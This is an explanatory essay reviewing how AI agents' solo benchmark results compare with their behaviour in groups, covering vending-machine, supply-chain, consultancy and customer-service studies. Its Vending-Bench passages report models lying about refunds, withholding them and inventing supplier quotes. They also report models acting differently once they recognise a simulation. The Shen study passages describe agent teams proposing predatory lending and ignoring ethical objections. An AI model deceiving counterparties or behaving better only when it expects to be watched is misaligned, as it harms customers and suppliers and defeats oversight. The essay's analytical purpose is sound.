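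Compaction can't fully explain later models' results either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, finished well below Opus 4.7 at every effort level. Unlike Opus 4.8, it didn't do much better when it reasoned less.

A buyer who planned to put Opus 4.8 among rivals could probably have learned a lot from its poor solo result. An agent that leaves its machine empty can't win customers from anybody, and Opus 4.8 also lost to Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena, the version with rivals. Negotiating and spotting scams are useful wherever other agents try to get an agent's money.

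### Lying without any rivals

A solo run can show whether an agent lies to suppliers or cheats customers, even though it gives the agent no chance to join a cartel.

Opus 4.6 deceived both customers and suppliers while setting its Vending-Bench record. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that it avoided paying refunds, and Andon Labs says that Opus 4.6 and its successors lied about having paid them. Opus 4.6 also invented quotes from other suppliers to negotiate better prices.

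The scoring gives an agent a reason to withhold refunds. If a customer asks for $2.50 back, paying lowers the final balance by $2.50. Refusing seems to have no effect on later sales, since the published summary of the design lists day, season, weather and price as influences on sales, but not reputation. In a real office, the customer would probably tell their coworkers about the refusal.

Without runs in which the same model behaves honestly, we can't tell how much of Opus 4.6's record total came from cheating and how much from good management. If a run included 300 refund requests for $2.50 each, refusing them all would save $750, less than a third of the $2,539 by which Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro. The invented quotes might have been worth more, because a lower wholesale price increases the profit on every can.

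The most dishonest model does not necessarily earn the most. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was offering a lower price, and it still earned much less than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did badly but behaved much better, and neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic reports clear cases of the earlier deception. If Anthropic is right about the training, though, the same kind of practice made Opus 4.7 both a better trader and a less honest one. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without this side effect.

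Reports disagree about whether Opus 5 earned its record balance alone or against rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids on the way to that balance, and describes the run as competitive. TechFeed gives the balance, $11,182, as the solo average and puts the result against rivals at about $7,000. If TechFeed is right, the press coverage has mixed up the two versions of the test, and it isn't clear whether Opus 5 fabricated those bids when it was alone.

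Other solo tests of conduct can give a more flattering picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls the model well aligned, with a low overall rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 ranks that model as the company's most aligned yet on an automated audit, in which other models put it through many simulated situations. These findings can be consistent with the vending results, since a model can behave well in most situations and badly when money is the only measure of success. A clean record in one solo test is therefore weak evidence even about another.

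The model's reasons for behaving well matter too. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to be reasoning about the consequences for itself, such as a penalty built into the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics and integrity. A model that is honest only for fear of getting caught may behave differently when nobody is checking. Fable 5 gives some reason to worry about this. It would lie in negotiations but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an act is than on how easy it is to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

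### "Do whatever it takes"

A serious objection to treating any of this as evidence about character is that an agent that refuses a refund to a simulated customer may simply be playing the game it was given. Each agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, included the instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. People often lie in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and we don't usually conclude that they are dishonest at work.

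The usual reply is that a well-behaved model should keep its standards anyway. Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game in which lying is allowed, but this prompt contains nothing about lying. Many people would pay the refunds even if they knew the customers were fake and only the balance counted. A model that thinks its instructions call for fraud could also check whether the person meant that. A shop owner could easily write "do whatever it takes" without intending to authorise theft.

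Andon Labs reported that under the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid every refund customers asked for and quoted real prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 paid no refunds and made up quotes. The prompt therefore can't be the whole cause of Opus 4.7's cheating. It may still be part of the cause, since the comparison didn't test Opus 4.7 with gentler instructions.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the simulation rather than the wording. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI researcher Henry Shevlin said that current models understand their situation well, including when they are being tested. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic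 copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

If models cheat only because they know that nobody will get hurt, they might treat real customers better. Anthropic tried to check how much this awareness matters by altering Opus 4.8's internal representations to suppress it, and found only modest changes in behaviour. But that test used other evaluations, and Opus 4.8 already behaved fairly well on Vending-Bench, so the result doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would have done if it had believed its customers were real.

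Shevlin was more optimistic about publicly available models, because these have usually had final rounds of alignment testing that make misbehaviour harder to elicit. That may not be much reassurance here, because Anthropic states in the Opus 4.6 card that its evaluations, which include Vending-Bench 2, cover the public version of the model unless it specifies otherwise.

Andon Labs could settle much of the argument about the prompt with a fairly cheap experiment. It could run the same models under three prompts: the current instructions, a neutral request to run the business well, and an explicit request to deal honestly with customers and suppliers. If the lying stopped under the neutral request, the critics of the prompt would be largely right, and owners would mostly need to word their instructions carefully. If the lying continued even when the instructions asked for honesty, it would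 be very hard to blame the prompt.

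## The same model tested alone and then among others

An agent that earns less in Vending-Bench Arena than it did alone may simply have had fewer customers. Some studies allow a closer comparison by keeping the model or the task the same and changing who else takes part. Inventory is a good place to start because researchers have studied both the solo and group problems for decades.

### One shop, then four firms

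In the one-period stocking problem, a seller orders newspapers without knowing how many people will want one the next day. Each copy costs c and sells for r, and unsold copies are worthless. Each copy too few loses r − c in profit, and each copy too many wastes c. The order that maximizes average profit covers all demand with probability (r − c)/r. Suppose a copy costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The probability is 75%, so the best order is 75. People tend to order too close to average demand, which is 50 here.

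The Beer Game, a classroom exercise that business schools have used since the 1960s, puts four sellers in a chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how much to order from the next firm up.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models. In their version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. Each week, a firm pays 50 cents for each case in stock and $1 for each case it owes its customer. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. They all share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs down, so the setting is cooperative and the usual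 failure is miscoordination.

### Why orders swing more at each step

Customer demand in the Beer Game hardly changes, but the factory's orders often swing wildly, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Panic causes some of it, but Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) showed in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* that a calm firm with a sensible forecast causes it too.

Suppose a firm forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. It keeps enough stock, counting what is already on order, to cover L periods at that average. Each order replaces what the firm has just sold and adds any change in the stock target. When the latest demand Dₜ enters the average, the oldest figure Dₜ₋ₚ drops out, so the target changes by L(Dₜ − Dₜ₋ₚ)/p. The order is therefore

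q = (1 + L/p)Dₜ − (L/p)Dₜ₋ₚ.

If demand in each period is independent of the others, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², or

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 2.12. If customers buy ten extra cases one week, the firm orders 14 extra, and five weeks later it orders four fewer than usual. The formula gives a lower limit, because a firm's orders will vary more if it also raises its safety stock when demand looks volatile.

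Authors count the delay in different ways, which changes the numbers. Here, L is the number of periods of demand that the stock target has to cover. Long and colleagues say that L is commonly set to the delivery delay plus one, because a firm that orders once a period also needs enough stock to last until its next chance to order. If the 2 in the example were only the delivery delay, L would be 3 and the ratio would be 2.92.

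If three of these firms are in a row and each sees only the orders of the firm below it, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12 at each firm, reaching at least about 9.5 times the variance of customer demand. (The exact rule gives about 13.5, because a firm's orders aren't independent from week to week even when customer demand is.) If all three firms can see customer demand and use the same average, their delays add up to L = 6, and the formula gives about 6.3 times the variance of customer demand. Sharing the data stops each firm from basing its forecasts on another firm's exaggerated orders, but the firms still have to wait for deliveries.

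A solo inventory test usually has a supplier who delivers whatever the agent orders. The score counts the agent's own stock and shortages, so erratic orders lower it only if they make those worse. The test doesn't include the firm that would have to cope with such orders, so the harm to that firm is another externality, like the customers' loss under a cartel.

A tester could calculate the variance of the agent's orders from the solo records, but those records can't show how swings in its orders would later affect the agent itself. In a chain, a supplier who gets a huge order may run out and ship late. The agent sees its shortage growing and may order even more, which makes the supplier's problem worse.

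### Five models in AIM-Bench

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on both the one-period problem and the Beer Game. In the one-period problem, they measured how far each model's orders drifted from the best order (0) towards average demand (1). GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, meaning its orders went past the average. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no such bias.

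In the Beer Game, Gemini had the worst bullwhip effect of the five. Zhao and colleagues divide the standard deviation of orders at one level by the standard deviation at the level below, and report ratios of 19.22 and 28.61 for Gemini. The formula above uses variances, so the figures to compare with 2.12 are the squares of these ratios, about 369 and 819. Ratios like these can get very large when demand at the bottom barely varies.

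It would be easy to conclude that skill at stocking one shop is useless in a chain, or even harmful. But AIM-Bench also includes a solo task in which one warehouse orders repeatedly, and two larger supply networks. The average costs per period look like this (lower is better, and the columns use different scales):

| Model | One warehouse | Beer Game | Two-level warehouse network | Supply chain network |
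|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 20.71 | 879 | 657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 542 | 30.38 | 1,549 | 773 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 649 | 21.28 | 1,779 | 1,039 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 14.72 | 1,048 | 1,007 |
| GPT-4o | 1,090 | 15.14 | 1,498 | 1,376 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on two tests, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The ranking in the single warehouse has a correlation of −0.6 with the ranking in the Beer Game, 0.2 with the two-level network and 0.9 with the supply chain network. The solo ranking therefore predicts the group ranking well for only one of the three group tasks. With only five models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.6 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

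The two tasks also differ in delivery times, which are random at the single warehouse and fixed in the Beer Game. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle uncertainty about quantities better than uncertainty about timing. That difference, rather than the presence of other agents, could explain why GPT-4o had the highest costs at the warehouse and nearly the lowest in the Beer Game.

They tried two remedies. Prompting for slower, more reflective reasoning reduced Qwen's drift towards the average from 0.7 to 0.255 under one wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 under the other. In the Beer Game, letting agents see information about their partners cut Qwen's bullwhip ratios from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. Given the same information, GPT-4o mostly copied its partners. This brought its ratio close to zero, which is an excellent score on this measure even though the agent wasn't managing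 its own stock.

### The same chain, run thirty times

Long and colleagues asked whether a chain of language models behaves the same way each time. They compared the models with student teams from Georgia Tech, who averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. A small Qwen model (Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text, Qwen2.5 3B in one table) averaged $728 without help. With a spending limit and access to customer demand, it averaged $652, about 80% less than the students.

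The other models compare less well with people. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142, a third less than the students' average but more than the $1,735 spent by the median team of the eleven. Four bad teams raised the students' average. The eleven exclude a team that spent $208,920, which Long and colleagues treated as an anomaly.

Costs also varied widely from run to run. Across 30 runs of a 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's chain cost $3,927 on average and $8,644 in its worst run. The Qwen chain averaged $1,585, and its worst run cost $2,847.

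To see where the variation came from, Long and colleagues gave every Qwen run the same customers and instructions. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks. The pattern was the same when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it. They call this pattern "agent bullwhip".

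The same model ran all four firms. Anyone who had tested it only as a retailer would have found it quite reliable.

Their simplified model of the chain shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's stock target wobbles randomly from week to week, with variance σ². A high target makes this week's order larger, and next week's order smaller when the target returns to normal, so the wobble adds 2σ² to the variance of the orders. The next firm up amplifies this as it would a real change in demand, and adds a wobble of its own. If firms cover two weeks of demand and give the latest week a weight of 0.2 in their forecasts, the paper's theorem implies that each firm multiplies the variance it receives by at least 1.98. The wobbles then produce an order variance of 2σ² at the first firm and at least 29σ² at the fourth.

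Long and colleagues tried several ways to steady the agents:

- They asked the model for 10 or 100 answers per decision and took the most common one. This didn't help. If a model's usual way of ordering is bad, the most common answer will be bad too.
- They limited each firm's spending. In the 25-week game, this cut the Qwen chain's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%.
- They told every firm the current customer demand, which reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.
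- They trained Qwen on simulated chains, using the experience of all four firms to update one shared model. This worked best, reducing the average cost to $952 and the worst cost to $1,353.

They also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's experience and costs. The resulting chain did worse than one with no training.

Selfish goals alone don't seem to explain the last result. Long and colleagues stress the value of feedback about the whole system, but the successful training they report also scored each agent on its own costs, because that worked better than scoring every agent on the chain's total. The bigger difference is that the successful model learned from all four positions. A model that has been the wholesaler in training may place less disruptive orders when it is the retailer. But the separately trained models also each had only their own firm's experience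 to learn from, so the comparison can't isolate the reason.

The link between an agent's independence and its results can also depend on its position. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) put language models in all four roles of a ten-week Beer Game and measured each one's independence by counting how many tasks it set itself and how often it asked for help. Independence was only weakly linked to cost overall, but more independence was associated with better results for firms near the factory and worse results for firms near the customer.

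None of these inventory studies tests the same agent in one position with both scripted and live neighbours. A tester could easily do this by recording the retailer's orders from one game, playing them back to a wholesaler agent with a scripted distributor above it, and then running the same wholesaler among live agents.

### One adviser or a whole firm

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model working alone and as a team. The paper defines an "AI Organization" as agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, and the main results are for Claude Opus 4.1.

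In ten of the twelve tasks, the model acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In the organisation, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing. This makes the comparison fairer, because both setups encouraged the model to consider several points of view.

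Seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, so a low ethics score means the model departed from its developer's standard.

The other two tasks were software projects, which Shen and colleagues scored by running the finished code. One recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. The researchers based the ethics scores on the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

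With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the consultancy organisations scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The gaps in the software tasks were smaller but in the same direction. Organisations scored 0.09 higher on business and 0.14 lower on ethics for news, and 0.16 higher on business and 0.15 lower on ethics for sepsis.

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers. These borrowers often extended their loans or paid late fees, and many were poor or from minority communities. In one example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 on business and 7 on ethics. An organisation of agents given the same request proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, and advised the bank to keep documents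 ready for "regulatory defense". Its proposal scored 5.5 on business and 2.5 on ethics.

Part of this pattern comes from the business rubric, which scores proposals on whether they tackle the client's actual problem instead of an easier or more ethical one. An agent that changes a harmful request into a harmless one therefore loses business points for the same decision that earns it ethics points. The consultancy's higher business scores show that organisations gave clients more of what they asked for, but not necessarily that the advice would have made more money.

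### Refusals and human judges

On the original 1-to-7 scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations across the ten consultancy tasks. Part of this gap comes from refusals, which get top marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of its original size. On the task about growing a social media company, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 6.53, compared with 3.41 for organisations.

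The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious language. To check, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know which system had written a proposal or what score it had received. They gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organisations' proposals 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Without the 14 refusals, the human averages were 0.70 and 0.38.

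The human ratings make it hard to dismiss the gap as a quirk of AI grading, but they aren't very precise. Only one member of the public rated each proposal, and each rater saw proposals from only two or three tasks. Both checks cover only Opus 4.1 in the consultancy.

### Narrow jobs and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why organisations behaved worse, and found two patterns.

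The manager divided the task into smaller ones, and each agent then focused mostly on its own part. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue did their work without raising any. A single agent given the whole request always discussed the ethics.

When an agent objected, the objection often had no effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored emails that raised objections and later stopped writing to the senders. An agent that refused to take part dropped out of the conversation, and the others finished the proposal. In the software teams, agents more often deferred to one another. One agent wrote a script that favoured false articles and asked another for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the script anyway.

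These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts, not from an experiment that changed one thing at a time. Someone could test them by giving every agent the full request, or by preventing agents from dropping a colleague from their emails.

In one of the news teams, it is hard to tell bad conduct from bad coordination. One agent wrote documentation saying that the team would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent, and the articles got 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million. The ranking could easily have been a sign error that happened to help the business, without any agent intending it.

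It doesn't matter to readers of the news site which it was. But a more capable model should make fewer sign errors, though it might still leave objectors out.

### Models without the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, and the results were much more encouraging. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
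|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On average, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, as the carry-over view predicts. But a few Opus 4.5 organisations still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores on the car plant and election tasks.

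In the news task, the gap stayed the same. Opus 4.5 scored 0.213 higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 when both worked alone, and Opus 4.5 organisations scored higher than Opus 4.1 organisations by the same amount. This put an Opus 4.5 organisation slightly above a single Opus 4.1 agent. The solo test correctly predicted which model would recommend fewer false articles in a team, but not how many a team would recommend.

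The consultancy figures are stronger evidence against relying on solo testing, even though the gap between single agents and organisations closed. Alone, Opus 4.5 scored only 0.066 higher on ethics than Opus 4.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In organisations, it scored about 0.50 higher. A buyer who tested both models alone would have thought them about equally ethical and missed an improvement of about half the scale. This is partly because single agents already scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a solo test to show that one model was better.

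OpenAI's models showed no general gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations. Those scores were based on Anthropic's principles, which OpenAI didn't train its models to follow, so Shen and colleagues also wrote a rubric based on OpenAI's published Model Spec. With that rubric, single agents and organisations differed on only some tasks, including the bank loans, where the gap was 1.4 points.

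GPT-5 mini's agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and its single agents frequently did better on business than its organisations. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a GPT team that worked properly would behave worse than its members. But the OpenAI results do show that putting a model in a team doesn't always make it both more effective and less ethical.

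The evidence on Claude Sonnet 4 is less clear. The paper's main text reports gaps about as large as those for Opus 4.1, but the appendix describes notably lower ethics scores only for organisations whose agents were instructed to ignore ethics.

Two Opus models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Srinivasan and colleagues found none when they compared five Anthropic models. Opus 4.5 may have improved because of its training in agentic safety, because it is more capable, or for some other reason that Shen and colleagues couldn't observe.

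### What paired comparisons can and cannot show

If the same model behaves differently alone and among others, the difference can't be due to a change of model. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's principles when it works alone but not when it works in an organisation. The results for Opus 4.1 prove this, since a few clear cases are enough.

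The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because turning one agent into an organisation changes several things at once. The agents have separate memories and narrower jobs, and the consultants write to each other over several rounds, while the single agent only imagines a discussion. Some of the gap might come from the extra work rather than the presence of others. Shen and colleagues allowed the single agent more iterations in the software tasks for this reason.

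A third condition could help identify the cause by having one agent do all the sub-tasks in order, with the same total amount of text and its full memory. If it behaved as badly as the organisation, the likely cause would be dividing up the work. If it behaved well, the likely cause would be separate memories or how the agents treat each other.

The size of the gap also doesn't measure how often organisations misbehave in ordinary work, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which doing the right thing costs money. A team asked to fix a printer driver may never face that trade-off.

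We also can't infer much from these results about other kinds of groups. The agents in the main experiment were copies of one model with a shared goal, so none had a reason to undercut or deceive another. Shen and colleagues did vary the groups a little by sampling 90 consultancies of different shapes, with 3 to 16 agents, and instructing some agents to ignore ethics. The organisation's shape, including who reported to whom, made little difference, but adding a few agents with these instructions to an otherwise normal team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business performance.

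Testing one model alone and then among others can't show whether solo scores rank models correctly. Even with two models, a solo test with no predictive value would get the order right half the time.

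## Do solo scores predict how groups perform?

Several recent studies compare solo and group results across many models, or many combinations of models, tasks and teams. In all of them the agents share a goal, so the studies provide little evidence about competition, such as price wars between shops.

### A rule based on solo accuracy

The strongest evidence that solo scores can predict group results comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, wanted to know when a team of agents does better than a single agent running the same model. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both alone and in four kinds of team:

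- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a manager agent hands out sub-tasks and puts the results together.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate for several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

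Averaged over everything, working in a team made almost no difference (−0.3%), but the results varied enormously between tasks. This table gives the average solo accuracy on each benchmark and how far the best and worst kinds of team were above or below it, in relative terms:

| Benchmark | Task | Solo accuracy | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
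| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Financial analysis splits up well because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting tasks are harder to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work.

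Kim and colleagues then fitted one equation to all 260 results. It estimates accuracy from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the solo score and several measures of coordination. Write P for the solo score and A for the number of agents (on a log scale), each measured in standard deviations from its average. The terms that matter here are

0.250P + 0.040A − 0.236PA.

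The term 0.250P means that teams tend to do well where single agents do well, and no other factor had a larger weight than the solo score. Raising A by one unit changes the estimate by 0.040 − 0.236P, so extra agents help when the solo score is low and hurt when it is high. The change is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, or a solo accuracy of about 45%. More capable models also did better in every kind of team, as expected if solo rankings carry over to teams.

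The rule works quite well as a rough guide. In the table, at least one kind of team beats the single agent on all three benchmarks where the single agent scores below 45%, and no team beats it on two of the three where it scores above 45%. For configurations that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting, the equation picked the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a model based only on general capability and 20% for random guessing.

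The solo score is much worse at predicting how large the gain will be. Solo accuracy was nearly the same in web research, command-line work and financial analysis, but the best team's gain ranged from 2% to 81%. The equation doesn't predict accuracy very well either. It explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results using only general ability, number of tools and number of agents, and 37.3% when the solo score and all the other variables were included.

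The 45% figure is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate is −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the −0.236 estimate is exactly right, the crossing point could be from 0.3 standard deviations below the average solo score to 0.7 above it.

Finally, the rule covers only accuracy, so no one could use it to predict that a team would write a more effective but less ethical proposal, as Shen and colleagues' AI consultancies did.

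### Applying the rule to customer service

In the six benchmarks, an agent gets a task and then deals only with its tools and, in a team, with other agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on conversations in which an AI model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The customer reveals information gradually, and the agent has to follow a written policy. In the phone tasks, the customer also has to change settings on their own device.

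Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralised team of three running the same model. A manager talked to the customer, a database agent looked things up and made changes, and an adviser interpreted the policy. In most conversations, the team's budget allowed it to write about five or six times as many tokens as a typical solo agent.

They had 13 combinations of model and business in which the team passed basic checks that it was working. The team did worse in 12 and tied in one. Here are five of them:

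| Model and business | Solo success | Team success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, phone | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 (tie) |
| GPT-5-mini, phone | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 |

The rule clearly predicts a gain for only two combinations, the phone tasks with GPT-5-nano and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in both the team did worse than the single agent. The rule got the direction right in 10 of the 12 cases where it made a clear prediction, but always predicting that the single agent would do better would have been right in all 12.

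Running out of budget accounts for about three quarters of the average loss. Yang and Shi therefore removed the budget limit for the weakest combinations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's team then matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5-nano's team still did worse than the single agent on the phone tasks.

The team had a serious problem, though, because the manager never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools. Yang and Shi had decided in advance that a working team should carry out, exactly as written, at least 90% of the manager's orders to change something, but this team did so for only about 25%. About 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted another 41%. Showing the manager the definitions raised the figure to 13 out of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this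 fix.

The study is therefore weak evidence that well-built teams fail at customer service. It is better evidence against relying on solo accuracy alone, because a solo score doesn't measure whether a manager agent will have accurate information about what the other agents can do. A buyer who applied the 45% rule to the two phone results would have bought a team and got worse service than from a single agent.

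Which model plays the customer may also matter. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano's solo score on airline tasks fell from 42.7% to 37.3%, and its team scored 10 points higher than it did alone. The change could be due to chance, but it fits the general problem that an agent's score depends on who else is in the conversation, even when only the agent is scored.

A model's solo accuracy also varies from one business to another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 34% of the phone tasks but averaged 78% on the other two businesses. Qwen3.5-4b, the smallest model in the study, solved 95% of the phone tasks.

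### A statistical trap

A rule like this can look true when it isn't. The solo score is used to predict the gain from teamwork, but that gain is the team's score minus the solo score, so luck in the solo score affects both.

Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and the team scores 50% on a test. If the single agent gets lucky and scores 60%, using a team seems to lower the score by 10 points, and if it gets unlucky and scores 40%, using a team seems to raise the score by 10. With enough such pairs, you would wrongly conclude that teams help weak agents and hurt strong ones.

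Yang and Shi work out the size of this effect. Let β be the true change in the gain for each extra point of solo ability, and let λ be the share of the variation in solo scores that reflects real differences in ability. If you plot gains against solo scores, the slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ).

If λ is 0.8 and ability has no effect on the gain, the slope still comes out at −0.2.

To avoid this, Yang and Shi predicted the gain in one business from the model's solo scores in the other two. The estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68. Because the interval includes zero, their data can't show whether stronger agents lose more from teamwork.

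Kim and colleagues' equation predicts accuracy rather than the gain, so it avoids the problem in its most direct form. But their evidence includes a check in which the rule correctly predicted the direction of the gain for the best of the four teams in 15 of 16 combinations. With only 20 tasks per combination, luck could easily have affected both scores. Yang and Shi also note that the crucial −0.236 term is no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues' own correction for related results. Kim and colleagues seem about right to present the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law.

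### Several generations of open models

Hu and colleagues compared 41 models from several generations of two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so their results also show how solo and group skills change as models improve. Four of their seven benchmarks cover solo skills (maths, programming, graduate-level science and general knowledge). Two have questions about other people's thoughts and emotions, and the last has 198 questions about four coordination games.

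Between the first and third generations of Qwen, the average solo benchmark score of models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rose from 23% to 64%. Their scores on understanding other people rose from 44% to 55%. Coordination scores for models of this size stayed between 20% and 35% from the first Qwen generation to Qwen 2.5, and from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

The results for the larger models are a bit more encouraging than the paper's summary suggests. The paper's appendix gives three coordination scores for each model. For the Qwen models with 72 billion parameters, the average of the three rises from 39% in the first generation to 52% in Qwen 2.5, while the solo average rises more, from 42% to 71%.

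These rises are hard to compare, because ten points on one test may be harder to gain than thirty on another. Developers may also have put more effort into maths and programming than into coordination. If so, the study shows what recent training has improved, but not necessarily that coordination is a separate ability.

Solo and coordination scores still tend to rise together across the 41 models, so a tester choosing between a very weak model and a very strong one could probably trust the solo scores. They are less useful for choosing between models with similar solo scores. Qwen3-8B averages slightly higher than Qwen3-4B on the solo benchmarks (64% vs. 61%) but lower on coordination (35% vs. 47%).

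The models only answered written questions, though, so even the coordination test is really a solo test.

### Ten agents who can help for free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put agents in a live game and made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what.

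On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. The sender keeps a copy of any piece it sends. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, and every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

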